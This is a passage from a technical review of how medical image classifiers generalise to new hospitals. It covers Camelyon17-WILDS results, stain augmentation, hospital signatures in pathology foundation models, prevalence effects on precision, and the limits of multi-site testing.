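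Vadlamani and colleagues needed a model that does poorly at new hospitals to test a statistical technique that estimates how common tumours are from a few labelled patches and many model predictions. Their network was 96.6% accurate on the ID validation patches, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. They used the ID validation patches to decide when to stop training, so the most comparable earlier figure for the fifth hospital is 65.8%. The difference is well within the usual variation between runs.

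The model in their experiment seems to have missed tumours more often than it raised false alarms. Half of the patches from the two new hospitals contain tumour, but the model's average tumour probability across all these patches was only 33.9%. If it labelled about that share of them as tumour, about three-quarters of its errors were missed tumours, which are usually more dangerous than false alarms in a screening tool.

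### Why validation does not settle the choice

Even if some of the many networks one could train do well at the fifth hospital, it is hard to identify the best one without using the test labels. Validation patches from the training hospitals don't help. When Koh and colleagues chose models on those patches, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 points on the patches but 4.9 points at the fifth hospital.

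The fourth hospital, which is also new to the model, is not a reliable guide either. The four methods score within 1.3 points of each other there, and their order reverses at the fifth hospital. Ordinary training moves from last to first, while IRM and CORAL drop from joint first to the bottom two places. The differences at the fourth hospital are small enough to be chance, so the exact reversal probably means little. Koh and colleagues also plotted individual runs of ordinary training and found far more variation at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. This is partly because they stopped each run when its accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which evens out the scores there. They conclude that some models do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that nobody can reliably identify them from the training and validation data.

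Falahkheirkhah, Alvarez-Melis and Huynh (2023), in *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets*, provide a clear example. Their method compares the features of a batch of labelled images from the training hospitals with those of a batch of unlabelled images from the fourth hospital. It calculates the smallest total distance by which the first set of features would have to move to match the second, and adds this distance to the loss. They tried six weights for this penalty, with four runs each:

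| Penalty weight | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hospital (%) | 88.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Fifth hospital (%) | 79.9 | 85.7 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 73.3 |

Three of the weights gave 88.2% at the fourth hospital, but their accuracies at the fifth ranged from 79.9% to 85.7%, so validation could not rank the reasonable settings. It did rule out the largest weight, which did badly at both hospitals, and it selected 0.1, which came within a point of the best test result.

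The same table gives reason to doubt how much the penalty itself achieves. At a weight of 0.00001, the penalty probably has almost no effect, yet accuracy at the fifth hospital was already nearly 10 points above the original baseline. Falahkheirkhah and colleagues used a different network, a ResNet-50, and replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which rescales each image's features separately and may by itself remove some of the colour differences between hospitals.

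### Changing the stain

Pathologists usually stain tissue with the dyes haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories use different amounts and recipes, so the same tissue can look paler, redder or bluer. Gao and colleagues point out that stain colour is also misleading within the training data, because it correlates with the tumour label there. Each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, but individual slides may not, so the network can learn to associate an unusual colour with cancer if a slide of that colour contains a large tumour.

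This is a plausible explanation for the variation between seeds. Networks that rely on colour to different degrees can do equally well on familiar slides but very differently on slides with new colours, and how much a network relies on colour may depend on chance in training.

Stain augmentation removes the clue by recolouring the training images at random. It separates each pixel into amounts of the two dyes, changes those amounts slightly, and converts the result back into a colour. The conversion uses the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through a dye. For one dye and one colour channel, it is

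$$I = I_0\, e^{-wh}$$

where $I_0$ is the brightness without dye, $h$ is the amount of dye and $w$ is how strongly the dye absorbs that colour. Take a pixel in a nucleus where half the light gets through, so its value is about 128 out of 255. With 20% more dye, the share of light that gets through falls from 0.5 to $0.5^{1.2} \approx 0.44$, and the value falls to 111. A pale pixel that lets through 90% of the light changes only from 230 to 225, and empty glass does not change at all. Ordinary brightening or darkening would alter the glass as well, which a different stain would not do.

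Before WILDS appeared, Tellez and colleagues had found that stain augmentation could close the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on these slides. In their 2019 study, which Koh and colleagues cite, they trained on slides from one of the five hospitals and tested on the others.

On the WILDS split, Gao and colleagues compared random changes in stain colour with several general-purpose augmentations, again with 20 runs each. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

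| Training | ID validation (%) | Fifth hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3 (2.0) | 65.2 (2.6) |
| CutMix | 84.7 (2.6) | 60.9 (2.2) |
| MixUp | 86.9 (2.2) | 69.4 (2.1) |
| RandAugment | 94.9 (1.0) | 75.3 (1.7) |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7 (0.1) | 90.5 (0.9) |

CutMix pastes part of one image into another, MixUp blends two whole images, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen image operations. Stain colour jitter removed almost three-quarters of the errors that models made at the fifth hospital after ordinary training. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from about 11.6 points to 4.0, as one would expect if reliance on colour caused much of the variation. Gao and colleagues suggest that CutMix and MixUp do worse because they mix cell shapes, which the network needs to recognise cancer.

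### Why more patches do not help

Gao and colleagues call this kind of method a targeted augmentation. It randomises features that differ between domains but don't predict the label, such as stain colour, and preserves those that differ and do predict it, such as signs of advanced cancer. In the training data, nearly half of the patients at one hospital had later-stage cancer, while most patients at the other two had an earlier stage.

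They analyse the problem in a simplified linear model with $D$ training domains and $p$ features that vary between domains. Let $B$ be the extra error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all $p$ features. With fewer domains than features, the expected extra error of ordinary training on new domains is at least

$$B\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

With three training hospitals and 30 such features, ordinary training has at least 90% of the extra error it would have if it discarded all 30 features. This bound assumes unlimited data from each hospital, so collecting more patches from the same three would not lower it. Three hospitals give only three combinations of staining and disease stage, which is too few to show which features matter elsewhere. Mirroring the images does not help in this model either, because it does not change any feature that differs between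 hospitals.

With targeted augmentation, the model no longer has to learn from the data that colour is irrelevant, so its extra error falls roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$, where $D$ is the number of training domains. However, the proof that this beats ordinary training requires more than 50 domains. Simulations showed gains outside that range, but with only three training hospitals, the theory can explain why augmentation might help, and experiments are needed to show whether it does.

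### How strong should the colour changes be?

Results can depend on the strength of the stain jitter. In Hong's experiments, models trained with light jitter scored 80.4% and models trained with jitter four times as strong scored 88.4%, with five runs each. The difference is less than twice its standard error, if Hong's plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between runs. Hong's light jitter also scored 10 points lower than jitter of similar strength in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so other training settings seem to matter at least as much.

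Hong proposes to replace random changes with the most harmful ones. At each training step, the method searches for the change in stain that raises the network's loss most, within fixed limits, and trains the network on the recoloured images. With $W$ for the colours of the two dyes and $h$ for their amounts, it solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_W\| \le \tau_W,\; \|\delta_h\| \le \tau_H} \ell\Big(f\big(I_0\, e^{-(W + \delta_W)(h \odot (1 + \delta_h))}\big),\, y\Big)$$

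Here $\delta_W$ shifts the colour of each dye, $\delta_h$ changes its amount, and $\odot$ means each amount has its own multiplier. The limits on both changes come from the variation among 1,000 training images. They allow a dye's colour to shift by about 20 degrees in colour space and its amount to range from almost nothing to almost double.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
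| Ordinary | 63.9 ± 11.3 | 36.1 ± 9.4 |
| Recolouring to a standard stain | 78.0 ± 14.7 | 46.0 ± 17.5 |
| Strong random jitter | 88.4 ± 7.3 | 76.1 ± 13.5 |
| Most harmful stain changes | 93.9 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 0.9 |

The new method's lead of 5.5 points over strong jitter is only 1.6 times its standard error, so five runs are too few to show that it is more accurate on average. There is better evidence that its accuracy varies much less between runs, which is useful to anyone who can train only one model. Hong describes test accuracy as an average over slides, while Koh and colleagues average over patches, so the two papers' figures may not be exactly comparable.

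Hong also claims at least 95% confidence that each stain property of a new hospital will fall within the limits. This is too strong, because the calculation treats the 1,000 images as independent draws from all the stains the model could be given, but they come from three hospitals. At best, the guarantee applies to new images from those hospitals. Stains from a laboratory with a very different recipe could still fall outside the limits.

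### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining raises scores further. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) reports 96.5% at the fifth hospital, without using any data from new hospitals to choose the settings or the stopping point. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training. The method leaves the embedding layer, which first turns the image into features, as it was after pretraining and retrains the rest. This is meant to stop SGD from changing the layer too much and damaging what the network has already learned. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.4 points, according to the comparison that Falahkheirkhah and colleagues compiled.

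Gao and colleagues retrained a large version of CLIP on the same split. It reached 96.0% at the fifth hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. That gain of about one point compares with 25 points for a network trained from scratch. CLIP gained less partly because it misclassified only 4% of the patches without jitter. Jitter still cut those errors by more than a quarter.

### Two leaderboard tracks

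Koh and colleagues planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17 to separate the results of general and specialised methods. The first is for methods that could work on any kind of shift, so entrants must train from scratch and may not use colour-specific techniques. The second also allows stain augmentation, pretraining and other specialised methods.

| Method | Starting point | Fifth hospital (%) |
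|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | From scratch | 70.3 |
| Optimal-transport penalty | From scratch | 85.0 |
| Stain colour jitter | From scratch | 90.5 |
| Most harmful stain changes | From scratch | 93.9 |
| CLIP, ordinary retraining | Pretrained | 96.0 |
| Frozen embedding layer | Pretrained | 96.5 |
| CLIP with stain colour jitter | Pretrained | 97.1 |

Only the first two rows could belong to the restricted track. Most of the difference between freezing an embedding layer and adding an optimal-transport penalty could come from pretraining, but ranking all seven rows together might make freezing look like a much better method. A single ranking also makes claims of a record hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues described their 90.5% as a new state of the art in 2023, several months after the 96.5% result, which makes sense only if they are compared with other networks trained from scratch.

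Some ambiguity remains in both tracks. The open track still mixes gains from knowledge about staining with gains from extra data and larger networks. In the restricted track, RandAugment is a general method, but its usual set of operations includes colour changes. The optimal-transport method follows both rules but also trains on unlabelled images from the fourth hospital, which ordinary training does not use.

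### Has knowledge of the staining solved the problem?

One view is that the shift in Camelyon17-WILDS is mostly a change of colour, and that researchers overcame it because they already knew this. The size of the gain from stain jitter supports that view, as do the best methods' scores at the two new hospitals. With the frozen embedding layer, accuracy was 95.2% at the fourth hospital and 96.5% at the fifth. MBDG, a method that trains on synthetic images, scored 88.1% and 93.3%. Ordinary training does much worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, but these methods did better there. Like the earlier experiment with one extra training slide, this suggests that the fifth hospital's tissue is not much harder to classify in itself.

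If this view is right, a score of 90% with stain jitter is weak evidence that a model is robust to shifts nobody anticipated. Koh and colleagues wanted the dataset to test whether general methods can learn that stain colour does not matter from the data of several hospitals. Researchers who use stain jitter already know this and build it into the training, so their scores do not show whether a method could have learned it from the data alone.

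Colour probably doesn't account for the whole shift, however. Falahkheirkhah and colleagues examined the images with a network trained only on ImageNet and found many test patches in regions of the network's feature space with few training patches. The examples they inspected differed in the tissue itself as well as in colour. Stain jitter also left a gap of about 6 points between familiar patches and the fifth hospital, although some of that gap comes from the overlap between training and ID validation patches. CLIP did better than stain jitter without any special treatment of colour, but its training images are not public, so it is unclear how much stained tissue it had already seen.

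Gao and colleagues argue for using domain knowledge when there are too few training domains to show which features matter. Their argument is convincing for a hospital that wants an accurate tissue classifier. Stain jitter is easy to apply, its effect is far larger than the variation between seeds, and there is no practical reason to make a network learn from scratch what pathologists already know.

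The same approach helped less on two other datasets. For camera traps, Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species, so that the background changed but the habitat stayed plausible. This raised the macro F1 score, which gives every species equal weight, from 30.2 to 36.5 on new cameras. Using backgrounds from all cameras raised it only to 34.7, so knowing which features to preserve helped. For bird calls, a similar method raised the score on new microphones from 27.8 to 37.8. But the same models scored 50.2 on familiar cameras and 75.6 on familiar microphones, so large gaps remained. Hospital staining is an unusually favourable case, because one well-understood factor causes much of the shift and a short formula can simulate it.

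## Does accuracy at one held-out hospital predict accuracy at the next?

Results on Camelyon17-WILDS suggest that accuracy at one new hospital is a poor guide to accuracy at another. With ordinary training, the same networks were on average almost 15 percentage points less accurate at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. Koh and colleagues therefore warn that testing at a single outside hospital may not be enough, although this is the gold standard for medical models and many studies lack the data even for that. A sixth hospital could also differ from the first five in ways that the benchmark's designers deliberately left out.

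### What changes from one hospital to the next

| What can differ | Example | In Camelyon17-WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Colours and resolution depend on the make | Varies, with three makes across five hospitals |
| Staining and preparation | Laboratories use different dyes and cut sections of different thickness | Varies |
| Patients | Some hospitals see older or sicker people | Varies, but all are breast cancer patients in the Netherlands |
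| Organ | A model for lymph nodes may meet other tissue | Fixed |
| Prevalence | Cancer is more common at some hospitals | Fixed at half of the patches |
| Labelling practice | Experts differ on what to mark as tumour | One procedure for all five hospitals |

The benchmark fixes the share of positive cases and the labelling procedure, so neither can explain a fall in accuracy between its hospitals. For the same reason, it cannot show how accurate a model would be if either changed. A good score at the fifth hospital is better evidence about another Dutch laboratory than about a screening programme abroad, where patients, equipment and the share of positive cases may all differ.

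### Precision when tumours are rare

Sensitivity is the share of tumour patches that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of normal patches that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged patches that really contain tumour. It depends on the prevalence $p$, the share of all patches that contain tumour:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

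Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 10,000 patches:

| Prevalence | Tumour patches | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, so it does not reflect the fall in precision. The benchmark corresponds to the top row. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) estimates that about 95% of the patches in a whole slide are negative, which is close to the middle row. At 1% prevalence, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.9% to regain 90% precision. However, its negative answers become more reliable, since only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged patches contain tumour.

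The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. They may not, for instance if tumours at a hospital with more cancer are also larger and therefore easier to find.

Zech and colleagues set each of their pneumonia detectors to catch at least 95% of the pneumonia at each test hospital. The detector trained at Mount Sinai had a precision of 48% there, where about a third of X-rays showed pneumonia, and 1.1% in Indiana, where 1% did. Its specificity also fell, from 43% to 9%. But even if specificity had stayed at 43%, precision in Indiana would have been only about 1.7%, so the lower prevalence explains almost all of the fall in precision.

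The detectors' probabilities were also poorly calibrated at other hospitals. The slope of observed against predicted risk, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. A new hospital could not easily reuse the study's alarm thresholds either, because the researchers set each hospital's threshold using that hospital's own labels.

### From patches to slides and patients

A pathologist has to decide whether a slide contains cancer and how far the disease has spread in the patient. High patch accuracy does not guarantee that either decision will be good. Camelyon17-WILDS labels each patch by its central square, and one square centimetre of tissue has about 100,000 of these squares. If the tissue is healthy, a classifier with 99.9% specificity will still wrongly flag about 100 of them. A program that called a slide cancerous if it flagged even one patch would therefore call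 nearly every healthy slide cancerous.

Real systems need a rule for combining patch predictions, such as responding only to clusters of alarms. How well this rule works depends on where the errors fall, which patch accuracy does not measure. The rule easily filters out a hundred false alarms scattered over a slide, but not a hundred in one fold of tissue, which look like a tumour. Missing patches at the edge of a large tumour is harmless if the program finds the middle, but the same number of misses elsewhere could hide two whole micro-metastases.

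Errors accumulate again across a patient's slides. If a program wrongly flags 5% of healthy slides and its errors are independent, a healthy patient with five slides has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that pathology studies often use more complex slide-level measures, such as one that plots the share of tumours found against the number of false alarms per slide.

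A change of hospital can also affect patches and slides differently. If a paler stain lowers the predicted tumour probability of every patch by a similar amount, many tumour patches fall below the threshold and patch accuracy drops. The tumour may still stand out from the rest of its slide, and a lower threshold would then recover most of the loss. No threshold will help if the stain makes healthy tissue look like tumour.

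Label errors also limit patch accuracy. If 2% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 98%, and the best methods at the fifth hospital already score about 97%. The labels are probably least reliable at tumour edges, where a single pixel inside an outline makes a patch positive. Small tumours have more edge for their area than large ones, so label errors may be more common at hospitals with many small tumours. If so, they could explain some of the difference in accuracy between two hospitals.

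### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested each detector at several hospitals, so their results show how well the drop in performance at one hospital predicts the drop at another. The table gives AUC.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

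The detector trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and 0.025 lower in Indiana. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, and 0.046 lower in Indiana. Each detector's drop in Indiana was about half its drop at the other new hospital, but the Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the true drops could be equal.

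These losses also mix the effect of the shift with differences in difficulty. The Mount Sinai detector lost 0.085 at NIH, and the NIH detector lost only 0.055 at Mount Sinai. But NIH's X-rays were harder, and even NIH's own detector scored lower on them than Mount Sinai's detector did on Mount Sinai's X-rays. Comparing the two detectors on the same X-rays reverses the order. The Mount Sinai detector was 0.033 worse than NIH's own at NIH, while the NIH detector was 0.107 worse than Mount Sinai's own at Mount Sinai. Some of that 0.107 may be due to NIH having fewer X-rays with pneumonia (1,353, compared with 14,515 at Mount Sinai).

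The detector trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than at either home hospital taken separately. Its accuracy seems to drop sharply in Indiana only when compared with its 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled patients. Recognising the hospital helps on pooled patients but not within a single hospital, so a pooled score can exaggerate both how good a model is at home and how much accuracy it loses elsewhere.

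Labelling also differed. In Indiana, people assigned the labels after reading the radiologists' reports. At NIH, a rule-based program extracted them from the reports. At Mount Sinai, the labels came from a program trained on a few hundred hand-labelled reports, which counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels can score higher at an outside hospital if the labels there are cleaner.

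### Hospital signatures

Neural networks can recognise a hospital from traces spread across the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions and found that an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were an especially strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them.

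Tissue slides contain similar traces, which Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) call site-specific signatures in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. *Biased data, biased AI* measured how easily networks can detect them in 8,579 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from a network trained to recognise cancer types in the same collection reached 86%. Some of that increase may come from real differences in tissue, because a network that recognises cancer types can more easily identify an institution that supplied mostly one type.

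A signature can be present without lowering accuracy. It does harm if the hospital predicts the label in the training data, or if the features shift so much at a new hospital that the classifier's boundary no longer fits. Zech and colleagues showed the first effect by varying the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the rates at the two training hospitals were equal, the detector scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Both training sets contained the same kinds of X-ray, with the same signatures.

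### Do pathology foundation models group tissue by hospital?

Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a great many unlabelled tissue images. The network turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on them. One might expect pretraining on so many images to make the features similar across hospitals.

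To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index. For each patch $i$, they find the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar features. They then count how many of these neighbours show the same cancer type and how many come from the same medical centre:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_{ij} = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_{ij} = c_i)}$$

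Here $y_i$ and $c_i$ are the cancer type and centre of patch $i$, and $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are those of its $j$th neighbour. If, on average, 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75.

Researchers tested ten models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five centres, covering cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

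The team also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. For misclassified patches of breast and colon cancer, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth would come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

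A model may score below 1 on the index without identifying tissue poorly, because the centre can be easier to recognise than the organ. Every patch shows the stain, but some may not contain enough detail to identify the organ. An index of 1 is also ambiguous, because a model that recognised neither cancer type nor centre would score about 1 as well. In this dataset, two random patches have the same chance of sharing a cancer type as of sharing a centre (21%).

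Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the work to 20 models in a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 types of tissue or disease from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, the models' features identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. PathoROB's version of the index has a maximum of 1, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores from the preprint of 0.463 to 0.877. It also cites a correlation of 0.69 between a model's robustness and the size of its training set, but *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* found no clear relationship between robustness and the number of parameters.

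Models with a low index tended to generalise worse and make more serious mistakes. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. The example shows that a hospital signature can cause a dangerous error, but not how often this happens, which depends on how strongly hospital and diagnosis are linked in the classifier's training data.

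*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) criticises the PathoROB index for silently leaving out patches that have no neighbours of the kinds the index counts. Two models may therefore be scored on different sets of patches, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Which corrections helped?

Some corrections leave the foundation model unchanged. Stain normalisation recolours every image to a common standard before the model receives it, and batch correction adjusts the model's features afterwards to remove differences between centres. Kömen and colleagues found that such methods reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that performance still dropped between centres when the researchers combined stain normalisation with batch correction. Batch correction usually also needs a set of images from the new hospital, so it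 is a form of domain adaptation. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) instead adds robustness terms to the loss when training the small classifier.

Retraining the foundation model itself has raised the index much further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten models to make them less sensitive to scanners and staining, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows six of them. The first two score columns give the index on CAMELYON patches from the same five Dutch centres, none of which supplied images for the retraining. The last two give the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from Patho-Bench, such as grading tumours and predicting survival.

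| Model | Index before | Index after | Slide tasks before | Slide tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 | 54.0 | 55.8 |

Retraining raised index scores substantially, including for hospitals it had not included, and raised slide-task scores consistently but by only about two points. Before retraining, Phikon-v2 and GenBio-PathFM were almost at opposite ends of the index but scored practically the same on the slide tasks. These tasks do not specifically test new hospitals, so they are unlikely to reveal a more robust model's advantage. A direct test would train a classifier at some of the hospitals and compare its accuracy at the others before and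 after the retraining. Most of the team work for Waiv, the company that developed the method.

Filiot and colleagues also plotted Phikon-v2's features for the five centres. Before retraining, features from the three centres that shared a scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two centres each formed their own. If staining were the main influence on these features, the three centres should have separated too. The scanner therefore seems to affect this model's features more than staining does, although Koh and colleagues describe staining as the main difference between the hospitals. Replacing a laboratory's scanner may cause a larger shift than changing its dyes.

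The improvement may have a small drawback. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the index rose by 0.048 to 0.366, with the largest gains on CAMELYON patches. After fine-tuning, however, a TCGA patch's neighbours were slightly less likely to share its class, for every model tested. Filiot and colleagues observed no trade-off on their own benchmarks.

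### Auditing a model before it moves

Developers can also try to anticipate failures by simulating conditions at other hospitals. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built ModelAuditor, a program that uses language models to choose suitable simulated shifts, test a classifier on them and recommend changes to its training. They trained four standard networks on slides from four Camelyon17 hospitals and tested them at the fifth. AUC fell by 7% on average, and the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 22%.

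ModelAuditor recommended varying the stain and the appearance of the prepared tissue during training. This recovered more of the lost accuracy than a generic augmentation method did, but at most 15% of it. A new audit of one retrained network still concluded that it could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". The network had improved on the simulated shifts and at the real hospital, but not enough to show that it performed consistently.

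Kuhn and Buettner also applied the program to chest X-ray models trained on 224,316 images. It identified differences in equipment and imaging procedures as a risk and recommended random changes to geometry, colour and sharpness. Across their three medical applications, which also included skin lesions, they report recovering 15% to 25% of the lost performance. An audit like this can find weaknesses for less than half a dollar each, but the experiments do not show that it can predict a model's accuracy at a particular hospital.

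*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* compared 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of tumours from slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). The correlation between a classifier's AUC on the original slides and its measured response to four simulated stains was only −0.28. Choosing the classifier with the highest score at one hospital would therefore do little to ensure that it can handle another hospital's stain, which is another reason to test robustness separately.

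### What several hospitals can establish

Testing at more hospitals gives a better estimate of a model's average accuracy and of how much it varies. It narrows the range of plausible results at the next hospital only up to a point. Suppose the hospitals are a random sample from all those where the model might be used, and accuracy varies between them according to a normal distribution. After tests at $k$ hospitals with average accuracy $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

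$$\bar a \pm t_{k-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

where $t_{k-1}$ is a multiplier that is very large for small samples. With ordinary training, the two held-out hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS give a standard deviation of 10.3 points. With this value of $s$, the interval changes as follows:

| Hospitals tested | Range around the average (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 161 |
| 5 | ± 31 |
| 20 | ± 22 |
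| Unlimited | ± 20 |

Results from two hospitals give no useful prediction, since the interval for the next hospital's accuracy is wider than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Results from twenty are nearly as informative as results from an unlimited number, but the next hospital could still be 20 points below average. That remaining uncertainty shrinks only if the model's accuracy varies less between hospitals. The scores of the pretrained network with a frozen embedding layer, for instance, differed by only 1.3 points between the two hospitals, but with so few results the interval still extends about 14 points either way.

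The hospitals in published tests are seldom a random sample. They tend to be those that have digital scanners and share data, so a hospital with older equipment may fall outside the range they cover. Even without a random sample, one bad result in a properly run test at an outside hospital is enough to show that a model does not work everywhere.

Some faults can go undetected no matter how many hospitals a model is tested at. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube and so score well wherever doctors use the same treatment. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube, it could miss the untreated cases that doctors need it to find. To find such a fault, researchers have to test the model on the patients for whom doctors would use it. Zech and colleagues therefore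 call for real-world trials at a variety of sites, including checks on whether the model improves diagnosis.

### The case for a local check

If results from other hospitals cannot closely predict a model's accuracy at a given hospital, that hospital can measure it directly. A small sample is enough to catch a serious failure. If the model finds all of 30 known tumours from different patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of similar tumours. If the sample leaves out small and difficult tumours, the result will be too favourable.

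Precise estimates take much more work. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 140 positive cases. If 1% of patients have the disease, that means collecting about 14,000 unselected cases, which may take a small hospital years. Indiana's 39 X-rays with pneumonia are too few for an estimate this precise. Local checks therefore work best when combined with tests at other hospitals, which can detect moderate losses that a check at one hospital would miss.

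A local sample can also correct a model's output. Vadlamani and colleagues start from a standard method for estimating prevalence, which averages the model's predictions over many unlabelled cases and then adds the model's average error on a few labelled ones. At the two new Camelyon17 hospitals, their model underestimated the share of tumour patches by about 16 percentage points. A representative labelled sample would reveal this error, and adding 16 points to the estimate would correct it.

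They also use the labelled patches to adjust the individual predictions. With 500 labelled patches, this reduced the variance of the remaining errors by 40%, but with 25 it increased the variance by 7% because so few patches gave an unreliable correction. The method assumes that the labelled patches are representative of the hospital, so 500 patches from one slide would be a poor substitute for 500 from many.

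Testing a model once at each hospital may not be enough. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and pneumonia appeared in 41% of the ward X-rays and 33% of the emergency ones. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only when they looked through the images after the experiment. A model developed and tested within one hospital could therefore learn to predict pneumonia partly from the equipment used, and its accuracy in one department might not hold in another.

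## Do methods made for domain generalisation beat ordinary training?

Stain augmentation works at new hospitals because researchers know that staining differs between laboratories. In many other applications, nobody knows in advance what will differ in the next domain. Many domain generalisation methods therefore compare the training domains and train the network to rely on whatever stays the same across them. Their inventors usually report higher accuracy than ordinary training achieves. When the comparison is made under equal conditions, most of these gains shrink or disappear, but a few methods still clearly beat ordinary training.

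### Leaving out one domain at a time

Researchers usually test these methods with a leave-one-domain-out protocol. PACS, one of the most common datasets, has 9,991 pictures in seven categories, such as dogs, guitars and houses, and in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To get a score for sketches, they train a model on the other three styles and test it on the sketches. They repeat this for each style and average the four accuracies, so a PACS score describes a training method rather than a single model.

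With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 97.2% on photographs, 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, an average of 85.5%.

The best published average accuracy on PACS rose from 69.2% in 2017 to 87.8% in 2020. Part of this rise came from a change of network, as Yu and colleagues point out, because researchers moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to the larger ResNet-50. A new method tested on a new network can score much higher than an old method on an old network even if the new method adds nothing.

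### DomainBed

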